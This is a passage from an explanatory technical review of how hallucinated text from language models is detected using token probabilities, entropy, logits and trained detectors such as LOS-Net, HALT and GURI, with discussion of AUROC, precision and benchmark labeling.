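# Detecting hallucinated text with uncertainty and input attribution, and whether a language model can flag its own errors

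## What counts as a hallucination, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. Its output is nearly always fluent, even when it is wrong. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when it is false or when the source document the model was given does not support it. Hallucination detection is the task of flagging these statements automatically. Some detectors look facts up in an encyclopedia or on the web. Others use numbers from a model's own computation, such as the probability of each word, the probabilities of the likeliest alternatives, and the influence of each word in the prompt. These numbers can be used when no outside reference is available, but they do not measure truth directly. Experiments are needed to find out how closely they track it, and whether the model that wrote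 a text yields better numbers than a second model reading it afterwards.

### From prompt to next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of longer ones. It turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list at every position and uses a step called attention to mix in information from earlier positions. The lists that the layers output are the model's hidden states.

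From the top layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "Canberra" with a logit of 3, "Sydney" with 2 and "Perth" with 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities come to 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

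The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, this toy model would answer "Sydney" about one time in four. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. No step checks whether the answer is true. A false answer may be an unlucky draw when the right answer was more probable, or it may itself be the most probable answer by a clear margin. This difference matters a great deal to any detector that uses probabilities.

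The other quantity a detector may use is a gradient, which is a collection of slopes. If one number in the embedding of the prompt token "Australia" changes by a tiny amount, the logit of "Sydney" changes a little too, and the slope is the change in the logit divided by the change in that number. The gradient contains one such slope for every number in every embedding. Steep slopes at a token mean that the logit is sensitive to small changes in that token's embedding. Software computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the model.

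### False to the world, or false to a source

The literature separates factual errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the prompt or with a document supplied in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful to the article and false. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that one kind of error can occur without the other. If the article had the year wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake, and a summary with the right year would be true but unsupported by the article.

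An older pair of terms divides hallucinations differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. These distinctions matter for detectors that trace influence back to the input. When a model makes a faithfulness error, the prompt contains a document, and a detector can measure whether the output depended on it. When a model answers a bare trivia question, the prompt contains only the question, and any support for the answer is in the model's weights.

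*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" in language research changed from unfaithfulness to a source to factual error of almost any kind. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the word for such errors and count hedged answers ("I'm not sure, but maybe...") separately, because readers can already see that a hedged answer may be wrong. When they tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, hedged answers received the highest average hallucination score, 0.61, compared with 0.54 for answers that stayed wrong under every rephrasing of the question and 0.43 for answers that some rephrasing corrected. The scores varied widely between detectors,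 but a detector can evidently look good by finding errors in answers that were already marked as uncertain. Most of the experiments discussed below don't separate hedged errors from confident ones, so "hallucination" here has the broad sense of generated content that is false, or unsupported by the source the model had.

### What a detector can read

A detector's access to a model's computation depends on who runs the model. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort detectors into black-box methods, which use only the text; gray-box methods, which also use probabilities; and white-box methods, which use hidden states and other internals. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) lists gradients among the white-box signals. Researchers define these categories differently, and Belikova and Rykov count token probabilities as white-box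 access.

Commercial models often allow only gray-box access. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, exposes the leading candidate tokens and their probabilities but no hidden states. Nobody outside the company can compute gradients through it, so an outsider who wants gradients has to run the finished text through a different, open model (a procedure called forced decoding) and use that model's internals. This is one reason the comparison between the model that generated a text and a different model that processes it matters in practice. Across 17 datasets and 16 detectors, Li and colleagues found that greater access raised the best attainable performance but did not guarantee robust gains.

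New detectors are usually compared with semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compute it by sampling several answers to one question and grouping those that imply each other. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group, although a measure that compared wording would count three different answers. The entropy over the groups is low when the answers share one meaning and high when they have many different meanings.

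The method requires extra computation, with ten sampled answers in the main experiments, and it targets only some errors. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. A misconception that the model repeats in every sample produces one group and an entropy of zero. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite case, an answer that stays wrong however one phrases the question.

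### Recall, precision and the base rate

A detector normally gives each token, claim or whole answer a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the user. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hallucinated items that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate.

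Most papers report the AUROC because it doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and task, using models such as LLaMA 2 that are now several generations old. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which means it put roughly one such pair in five in the wrong order. An entropy measure that ignores meaning averaged 0.691.

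AUROC captures recall but not precision, because precision depends on how common hallucinations are and AUROC does not account for that. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as capturing both. If 500 of 10,000 tokens are hallucinated, a detector that catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 400 hallucinated tokens and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Only about 30% of its 1,350 flags are right.

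Five percent is realistic for some test sets and far too low for others. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) report token counts for three test sets in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. One consists of answers from RAGTruth, a corpus in which models write from retrieved documents. The other two come from PsiloQA, whose makers provoke errors by withholding the context needed to answer a question. The table applies the same imaginary detector, with 80% recall and 10% false alarms, to each.

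| Test set | Hallucinated tokens | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 30% |
| RAGTruth, answers by Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 32% |
| PsiloQA, answers by SmolLM2 | 29% | 77% |
| PsiloQA, answers by TinyLlama | 59% | 92% |

A user who saw only the bottom row would think the detector nearly finished. Its AUROC could be identical in all four.

The problem gets worse for rarer targets. Gupta and Buscaldi tried to detect the exact token where a hallucination begins, and these tokens make up 2.4% of the SmolLM2 set. Their simplest probe, a small classifier applied to the hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.90. The area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.33, well above the 0.024 expected from guessing. But when its scores were converted to yes-or-no labels, only about a third of the tokens it flagged were correct,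 and it found 39% of the starting tokens.

Papers disagree about which measure to prefer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) chooses AUROC because it is robust to class imbalance. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the area under the precision-recall curve more informative because hallucinated tokens are sparse. AUROC is suited to comparing how well two signals rank the same items, because the proportion of errors does not affect it. For the same reason, it does not indicate how many false flags to expect in use.

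A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many errors at a tolerable rate of false alarms. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) tested five probability-based detectors on short factual claims in four languages. The best had an AUROC of 0.772. It caught 48% of the wrong claims when false alarms were held to 10%, and 23.5% when precision was held to 80%.

### Why scores from different benchmarks do not line up

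Belikova and Rykov argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark determines which errors occur, what counts as an error and the units used for scoring. Ranking methods by AUROCs collected from different papers can therefore mislead. Goldshtein and colleagues ran LOS-Net, a trained detector that reads only token probabilities, on answers by one small Llama model. It scored 0.80 on HotpotQA, where the model had to answer without supporting passages, and 0.63 on a version of Natural Questions that included them. Their new detector beats LOS-Net by 0.07 on average across the open models, less than half the gap between the two datasets.

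Even the ranking of detectors may not carry over from one model to another. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on a Llama and a Qwen model, each with about three billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.80, so detectors that did well on one model tended to do badly on the other. Four detectors are too few to show that rankings generally reverse, but the result is a reason to doubt a ranking based on a single model.

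Many benchmarks automatically label an answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a stored reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that these labels may record agreement with the reference instead of factual correctness. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, when TruthfulQA answers were labeled by a standard method that counts overlapping tokens, seven of eight combinations of model and detector were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The paper attributes this result to the labeler, because the detectors could still tell whether a model's sampled answers agreed with each other.

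The way a benchmark is built can also inflate a detector's score. Hallucinated examples that researchers manufacture may differ from genuine ones in style or vocabulary, and a classifier can learn that difference without measuring anything about the model. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares every AUROC above 0.85 with that of a baseline that uses only the surface text, and treats a gap below 0.05 as a sign of a possible artifact. Li and colleagues removed much of the variation by running all their detectors under one protocol, with one language model assigning the labels, but still found that a detector's effectiveness depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers.

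### Mu-SHROOM and the limits of human marking

Human annotation avoids the problems of automatic labels but has problems of its own. Mu-SHROOM is a dataset of model answers in 14 languages in which people have marked the hallucinated stretches of text, or spans, character by character. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues built it for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The organisers chose Wikipedia pages and wrote one factual question for each. They ran the questions through open models, 38 across all the languages, and for each question picked one fluent, relevant answer that appeared to contain hallucinations or something else worth marking. At least three annotators then highlighted the fewest characters they would need to change or delete to make the answer correct, using only Wikipedia to judge correctness.

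That selection step prevents the dataset from showing how often models hallucinate. It also favors crude strategies. A baseline that marks every character as hallucinated outscored one that marks nothing. The 154 English test answers come from three models of about seven billion parameters, all much weaker than current systems.

The competition's main measure was intersection over union (IoU), which compared the characters a system marked with those that more than half of the annotators had highlighted. It is the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in either. The best English entry scored 0.65. More than half of all submissions retrieved outside text, and a randomly chosen one of these beat a randomly chosen submission without retrieval about 70% of the time. Retrieval is thus a simple alternative to signals from inside a model, at least where a good reference exists.

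The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, also computed as an overlap, ranged from 0.87 in Italian to 0.49 in English. The English value is low partly because some English answers had up to twelve annotators, and the formula gives lower values for larger groups. Vázquez and colleagues recomputed agreement with smaller groups and concluded that group size does not explain all of the disagreement.

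Belikova and Rykov used the English test set to measure how well a person would do as a detector. The set holds 1,665 sets of marked spans, one for each annotator and text, or nearly eleven per text. They treated each annotator's spans as a prediction and scored them against the majority of the other annotators. The average IoU was 0.561. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.653 over characters and 0.288 when only spans with identical boundaries counted as matches. The competition's best English system had an IoU of 0.65, so it agreed with the majority about as well as a typical human reader did, and perhaps better, though the two IoU scores come from slightly different majorities. Much of the gap between 0.65 and 1 exists because there is no single correct marking.

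Some of these disagreements concern only a span's boundaries. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing annotations, one person's marks lay inside the other's, with the same number of separate spans. For example, one reader might mark all of a wrong price, "$1,699", and another only "699". The overlap is three characters out of six, so the IoU is 0.5. Scoring by exact boundaries would give zero, and scoring by whether the right sentence was flagged would give full marks. In an example, Belikova and Rykov score the same prediction against annotations by character, word, entity and sentence, each with its customary metric, and the scores range from 0.27 to 1.00. The unit and the metric change together, so the example does not isolate the effect of either, but it does show that "span-level" scores from different papers should not be compared without checking both.

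Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving metric that gives full credit to any prediction within a marked region. They also show that a detector can get a perfect score by predicting a single character inside every region, which covers just 3.1% of the marked text. They recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap.

Dentan and colleagues labeled whole claims instead of spans or tokens. In a price like the one above, they argue, it would be arbitrary to decide whether the dollar sign and the comma are hallucinated, since both could appear in the correct answer. They asked four newer models Mu-SHROOM's questions in four languages, split the answers into short claims by fixed rules, and had two versions of GPT-4 label each claim as correct or incorrect. They kept only the answers on which both versions agreed about every claim. This filter discarded 39% of the claims, and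 the discarded answers were longer on average. Agreement between two human checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on a sample taken before filtering and 0.92 on one taken after.

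## How do token logits, probabilities and entropy become a hallucination score?

The detectors that need the least compute use the probabilities a model already calculates at every position. They turn the probabilities at each position into a token score, then combine the token scores into a score for the whole answer.

### Scores for a single token

Three common token scores use the probabilities p(i) that softmax computes from the logits z_i:

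- **Negative log-probability:** −log p(c), where c is the token that appears in the text. It is 0 when p(c) is 1 and grows as p(c) falls.
- **Token entropy:** H = −Σ_i p(i) log p(i). It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all candidates are equally likely.
- **Margin:** the probability of the top candidate minus that of the second. A small margin means a close contest.

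With natural logarithms, the first two are measured in nats. Papers that use base 2 report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the model completes the earlier prompt, "The capital of Australia is", with "Sydney". The table gives the scores for two imaginary sets of probabilities.

| | Close contest | Confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Canberra | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0 |
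| Negative log-probability of "Sydney" | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Token entropy, in nats | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Margin | 0.04 | 0.94 |

In the first case the three candidates contribute 0.352, 0.361 and 0.202 to the entropy. The total, 0.915, is not far below the maximum for three candidates, which is log 3, or 1.10, so a detector would probably flag the answer. In the second case the answer is wrong even though all three scores look safe.

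Entropy also differs from negative log-probability in that it doesn't depend on which token the program picks. If the program had drawn "Canberra" in the close contest, the entropy would still be 0.92. The negative log-probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.82, so the right answer would look slightly more suspicious than the wrong one.

The chosen token can also have the same probability in very different distributions. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.5. The other half may belong to a single token, which makes the entropy 0.69 nats, or to fifty tokens with 0.01 each, which makes it 2.65 nats. A token with probability 0.1 may be the most likely one in a very even distribution, or an unlikely one that the program happened to draw.

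### What a raw logit holds that a probability does not

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c). The factor appears above and below the line in the softmax formula and cancels. Logits of 5.00, 4.91 and 3.21 therefore give the probabilities of the close contest, and so do logits of 25.00, 24.91 and 23.21. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging it shows what has gone missing:

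z_i = log p(i) + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every candidate at a position, so a raw logit is the log-probability plus a shared number, the general level of the logits there. Converting logits to log-probabilities therefore doesn't change the differences between candidates. Sydney's value is 0.09 higher than Canberra's in both sets, which is log(0.48/0.44).

The usual training objective depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the level of the logits, and only experiments can show whether that level helps to find errors. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report AUROCs for the mean, minimum and maximum of the logits and of the probabilities, for two models and three tasks. The logits did better in 14 of the 18 comparisons, usually by a few hundredths. The largest gap favoured the probabilities: when a Llama model judged the sentiment of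 film reviews, the mean probability scored 0.73 and the mean logit 0.59. Raw logits may carry some extra signal, but these results are weak evidence for it.

Programs often divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A T below 1 concentrates the probability on the leading candidates. At T = 0.5, the entropy of the close contest falls from 0.92 to 0.76, although the model's logits are the same, so entropies are comparable only at the same temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's interface and the widely used vLLM software typically return log-probabilities at T = 1, whatever temperature the user sets for sampling tokens.

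### What is lost when an interface returns only the top candidates

A vocabulary can exceed 130,000 tokens, but commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for at most 20 of them. These values leave out the general level of the logits and the tail of the distribution. If an interface returned only the top two candidates in the close contest, the entropy sum would be 0.71 instead of 0.92. Some methods rescale the visible probabilities to add up to 1, which would give an entropy of 0.69.

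Moslonka and colleagues derive a limit on this loss. Let K be the number of visible candidates, S the number from which the program may draw, and Q the total probability of the hidden ones. The missing entropy is largest when the hidden candidates share Q equally, so in bits it is at most

Q × log₂((S − K) / Q)

A study of 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, with S = 50, found a median Q below 0.0001 when ten candidates were visible, which limits the loss to about 0.002 bits. If Q were 0.05, the limit would be 0.48 bits. The loss is negligible at a typical position but can be large where the model spreads its probability widely, and those positions matter most to a detector.

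Ten candidate tokens per position seem to work nearly as well as a thousand. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a detector on a Mistral model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The detector's AUROC was 0.718 with ten candidates and 0.729 with a thousand.

### From token scores to an answer score

The most direct way to score an answer is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer. Long answers then look worse than short ones simply because they contain more tokens. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, survey the alternatives. The standard correction divides the sum by the number of tokens, L. Perplexity is the same average on an exponential scale:

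perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ_t log p(c_t))

It puts answers in the same order as the average negative log-probability, so the two have the same AUROC.

Averaging entropy over an answer can hide a single high-entropy token. Suppose the answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and each word and the full stop are one token. If "Sydney" has an entropy of 0.92 and the other six tokens have 0.05 each, the mean is only 0.17. The maximum is 0.92 and correctly identifies "Sydney" as the error. But the maximum would be just as high if the model had split its probability in a similar way between "The" and "It" as the first word. Moslonka and colleagues observed such false alarms from choices of style or sentence structure, especially near the start of answers.

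In the comparison by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the mean token probability had a higher AUROC than the minimum for both models on all three tasks. The maximum, which uses only the most confident token, was close to chance in five of the six cases.

Other methods weight the tokens unequally. Kang and colleagues describe two, MARS and TokenSAR, that raise each token's probability to a power before multiplying. MARS gives more weight to tokens that directly answer the question, and TokenSAR to tokens that matter most to the meaning. A different idea applies when the prompt contains a source document. Pointwise mutual information, in the form given in the survey, averages

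log [p(token without the source) / p(token with the source)]

over the answer. If a document raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.44 to 0.97, that token contributes −0.79. A value near zero means that the document made no difference to the token, which may be a sign that the answer does not rest on it.

### First-token confidence

In a short factual answer, the first token often settles which name will follow. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore ignore the rest. Their method lets the model write one answer, always taking the most probable token, and skips spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". At the first remaining token it takes the 100 most probable candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy H. The score is

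first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score ranges from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 for complete certainty. The example in which Sydney and Canberra have similar probabilities would score 0.80, and the confident error would score 0.97.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. The main competing method was semantic agreement, a relative of semantic entropy that scores an answer by the share of ten further answers with the same meaning.

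| Method | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model, 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant advantage over semantic agreement in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang say that their method matches semantic agreement, which requires more computation. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, so repeated sampling added little information.

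This result is specific to short answers. If a reply began "The capital of Australia is", the skipping rule as described would stop at "The", whose entropy has little to do with whether the model knows the capital. The experiment shows that one answer can be as informative as eleven. However, Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with perplexity or mean entropy, which take equally little compute, so the experiment does not show whether the first token is better than an average over all tokens.

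### Entropy production rate and its learned version

Moslonka and colleagues use the whole answer. Their entropy production rate is the mean, over all tokens, of the entropy of the top K candidates. Nothing needs training, and one generated answer is enough. They then add a learned version, which gives the candidates at each rank their own weight. At position t, the candidate of rank k contributes

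s(k,t) = −p(k,t) log₂ p(k,t)

to the entropy. For every rank, the method computes the mean of s(k,t) over the answer and its maximum. A logistic regression, fitted to answers labeled correct or incorrect, then learns one weight for each mean and each maximum. With K = 15 that makes 30 weights and a constant. The means capture general hesitation and the maxima capture single spikes.

The tests used four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. The learned detectors were trained only on labeled answers from TriviaQA, then applied unchanged to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and to a financial report. An AI judge labeled the TriviaQA and WebQuestions answers, and its labels matched human labels on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333 answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten more sampled answers, and HalluDetect is another trained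 detector that uses token probabilities.

| Method | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Financial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.694 |
| Entropy production rate | 0.774 | 0.653 | 0.820 |
| HalluDetect | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.846 |
| Learned version | 0.843 | 0.693 | 0.869 |

The learned weights improve on the plain average by 0.07 on the dataset that supplied the training examples and by 0.04 to 0.05 elsewhere. All four methods do much worse on WebQuestions, so the dataset matters more than the method. The last column measures how well the detector identified answers given without the relevant source pages, rather than wrong answers. For this test, Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about one 81-page company report and had the models answer with and without those pages. Entropy is evidently good at this task, and a system that retrieves documents could use it to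 detect failed searches.

The same weights also score each token while the model is still writing. Annotators from the research group found the resulting highlights acceptable in 78% of 334 samples. This figure measures how reasonable the highlights looked, not how many wrong tokens they caught.

### The shape of the entropy distribution

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that a mean discards useful information about how the entropies are distributed. Their Calibrated Entropy Score starts from a set of correct answers. It pools the entropies of all their tokens and records, for any value h, the fraction F(h) of these entropies that are no higher than h. A new answer then receives the score

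√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

The sentence about Sydney has a mean entropy of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.92. If 70% of the reference entropies are no higher than 0.17 and 95% are no higher than 0.92, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. An unsupervised version pools all answers, right and wrong, so it needs no labels.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. They first checked whether the distributions differ in shape by shifting the token entropies of correct and hallucinated answers to the same mean. A statistical test still distinguished the two groups in all 80 cases. But the test pooled the tokens of hundreds of answers, and with so much data even a slight difference becomes significant. Before the shift, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves had a median of 0.10, on a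 scale from 0 to 1.

The difference in shape was real but helped little in judging single answers. The new score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for plain mean entropy. This is partly because F never decreases, so applying it to the mean alone would leave the answers in the same order, apart from ties, and would not change the AUROC. Any improvement has to come from including the maximum. It also makes sense that the version without labels did equally well, since changing the reference set changes only how the mean and the maximum trade off.

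Using the maximum puts long correct answers at a disadvantage, because they have more chances to contain a high value. The largest of 50 independent draws from the reference distribution exceeds 98% of that distribution on average, compared with 91% for the largest of ten. Villani and colleagues also used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to measure performance, which could slightly favor their score.

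A proof shows that the score's rates of false alarms and missed errors can fall exponentially as answers get longer. It assumes that token entropies are independent draws from one distribution and that hallucinated answers have a higher mean and maximum entropy than correct ones, so it doesn't cover errors with low entropy. The score's practical advantage is that it needs only one answer, while semantic entropy and several other methods need many. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, but with AUROCs around 0.65, all the methods separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

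### Reading the scores in order: LOS-Net and HALT

Means, maxima and pooled distributions ignore the order of the tokens, but LOS-Net, a detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, uses it. At each position, LOS-Net receives the sorted probabilities of the top candidates, the probability of the chosen token and that token's rank. A small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, processes this sequence and outputs a score for the answer. The transformer has about one million parameters and learns from labeled answers.

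Using a thousand candidate tokens per position, LOS-Net detected hallucinations in HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.729 for a Mistral model and 0.726 for a Llama model. Semantic entropy reached 0.677 and 0.656. A similar network that received only the chosen token's probability and rank reached 0.697 and 0.667, so the probabilities of the unchosen candidates improved detection. On a new model or dataset, LOS-Net did not beat simple probability scores without further training, but it usually did after additional training on the new data.

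HALT, by Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treats the top 20 log-probabilities as a time series, much as one might treat readings from 20 sensors. It adds five computed features at each position:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities;
- the rank of the chosen token;
- the entropy of the 20 candidates;
- the same entropy without the chosen token;
- the change since the previous token in how close the contest is between the chosen token and its strongest rival.

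HALT runs a recurrent network, which carries a summary from one position to the next, over the sequence in both directions. It then averages the network's output over the 15% of positions where that output is strongest, so that a short burst of uncertainty is not diluted in a long answer. The network has about five million parameters and does not take the words as input.

Shapiro and colleagues assembled a benchmark of ten task types from existing datasets. They trained HALT on about 60,000 responses from four types (chat, summarization, question answering and turning data into text) and kept the other six, including mathematics and code, for testing. However, they used data from all ten types to choose the settings. Because the responses came from many sources, they ran each finished text through Llama 3.1 8B by forced decoding to obtain comparable probabilities, which makes Llama an observer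 model here. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses.

| Detector | What it reads | Macro-F1, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| HALT | log-probabilities | 0.670 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | text | 0.640 |
| Text classifier trained on HALT's data | text | 0.619 |
| Perplexity | log-probabilities | 0.340 |

The comparison with the third row is the most informative because both detectors were trained on the same examples. HALT scored 0.186 higher in mathematics but only 0.015 higher in code. The entropy among the unchosen candidates, a single feature that needs no trained network, scored 0.667 on code, compared with 0.477 for HALT.

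To test whether order matters, Shapiro and colleagues gave the same features to models that saw only summary statistics. The best of these reached an F1 of 0.430, while every network that read the sequence exceeded 0.550. Some of this gap may be due to how F1 works, since it depends on a threshold and the researchers used one threshold for ten very different tasks. On RAGTruth, where they also report AUROC, reading the sequence still helped, but much less: HALT scored 0.707 and the best simple entropy feature 0.663.

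HALT's macro-F1 rose from 0.593 with one visible candidate to 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with twenty. Switching models had a larger effect. When the researchers trained HALT on Llama's log-probabilities and applied it to Qwen's, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 of weighted random guessing. They recommend training a separate detector for each model, which takes minutes on one graphics processor.

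HALT outperformed LOS-Net on HALT's own benchmark, where a version of LOS-Net with the same number of parameters and the same 20 candidates scored 0.613. On two of LOS-Net's datasets, LOS-Net had higher AUROCs (0.69 and 0.77) than HALT (0.65 and 0.66), but LOS-Net had trained on the task and HALT had not.

### Adding the candidate words: GURI

All the methods so far ignore which tokens the probabilities belong to. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.48 and "Sydney" 0.44. Another time it gives "Canberra" 0.48 and "It" 0.44, because the answer could also begin "It is Canberra". The entropies can be identical, but the model is uncertain about the fact only in the first case. GURI, the detector by Goldshtein and colleagues, uses each token's identity as well as its probability.

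GURI splits the text of the top ten candidate tokens at each position with one fixed tokenizer, so that text from different models has a common form. Each piece has a fixed vector of 3,072 random numbers. GURI averages the vectors of a candidate's pieces, attaches the candidate's log-probability and uses a small network to reduce the result to one number. A transformer modeled on LOS-Net then processes these numbers across the whole answer.

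Goldshtein and colleagues tested three open models on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and the version of Natural Questions with passages. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.791 for GURI and 0.721 for LOS-Net with the same ten candidates. GURI scored higher in all nine, by 0.021 to 0.123. On answers by GPT-4.1, the average was 0.718 for GURI and 0.674 for LOS-Net. GURI scored higher on two of the datasets and 0.007 lower on TriviaQA.

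The reason the words help is less clear than the Canberra example suggests. Random codes contain no information about meaning, so they don't distinguish a rival such as "Sydney" from a harmless variant such as "It", and GURI must learn from its training examples which tokens go with errors. Replacing the codes with embeddings from a trained model, which give similar words similar codes, lowered the AUROC in all nine cases. When Goldshtein and colleagues retrained GURI with only the identities of the unchosen candidates, it did as well as the full version or slightly better. With only the words of the answer, it was 0.005 to 0.03 worse, so on average the answer's own text supplied more than half of the gain over LOS-Net. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the kinds of answers that tend to be wrong, which a text classifier could also do. Comparing GURI with such a classifier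 would help to settle this.

The labels add some doubt, because an answer counted as correct if the reference string appeared anywhere in it. The open models had to keep writing to 100 tokens even after they had finished answering, so a wrong answer could be marked correct if the string appeared in the leftover text.

GURI transfers between models better than LOS-Net. Goldshtein and colleagues trained each detector on one open model's answers and tested it on another's answers to the same dataset, without further training. GURI beat the transferred LOS-Net in 17 of 18 cases, and its average lead was more than 0.11 on every dataset. It also beat the best simple probability score for the new model in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was GURI trained on Ministral's HotpotQA answers, which scored 0.497 on Llama's, no better than guessing.

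Transfer between datasets was weaker. Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with the model unchanged, GURI averaged 0.733, LOS-Net 0.696 and the simple probability scores 0.623. When the model changed as well, GURI fell to 0.621 and lost its advantage over the simple scores. Between either of these datasets and Natural Questions, where the model had a passage to read, both trained detectors fell to between 0.51 and 0.53, while the simple scores, which need no training beyond the choice of statistic, averaged 0.591.

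## When do token-level uncertainty signals miss errors?

Token probabilities do not measure truth, so a detector that relies on them can miss an error when the model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong answer. The detector can also raise a false alarm when the model splits its probability among several correct continuations.

### Wording, meaning and truth

An identity about entropy helps to explain both failures. If every possible answer has exactly one meaning, the entropy of a model's answers splits into two parts:

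H(wording) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The left side is the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the answers the model might generate. The last term is the entropy that remains once the meaning is fixed, because several wordings can express that meaning.

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography that lists an actress's films as "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". Any order would be correct. Suppose a model always lists exactly these three films and is equally likely to use any order. Its entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, before the first title, 0.69 before the second and zero before the third. All of this entropy comes from the choice of order. Yet 1.10 is higher than the 0.92 in the earlier example, where Sydney and Canberra had similar probabilities, so a detector based on entropy would flag a correct list before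 it flagged real doubt about a capital.

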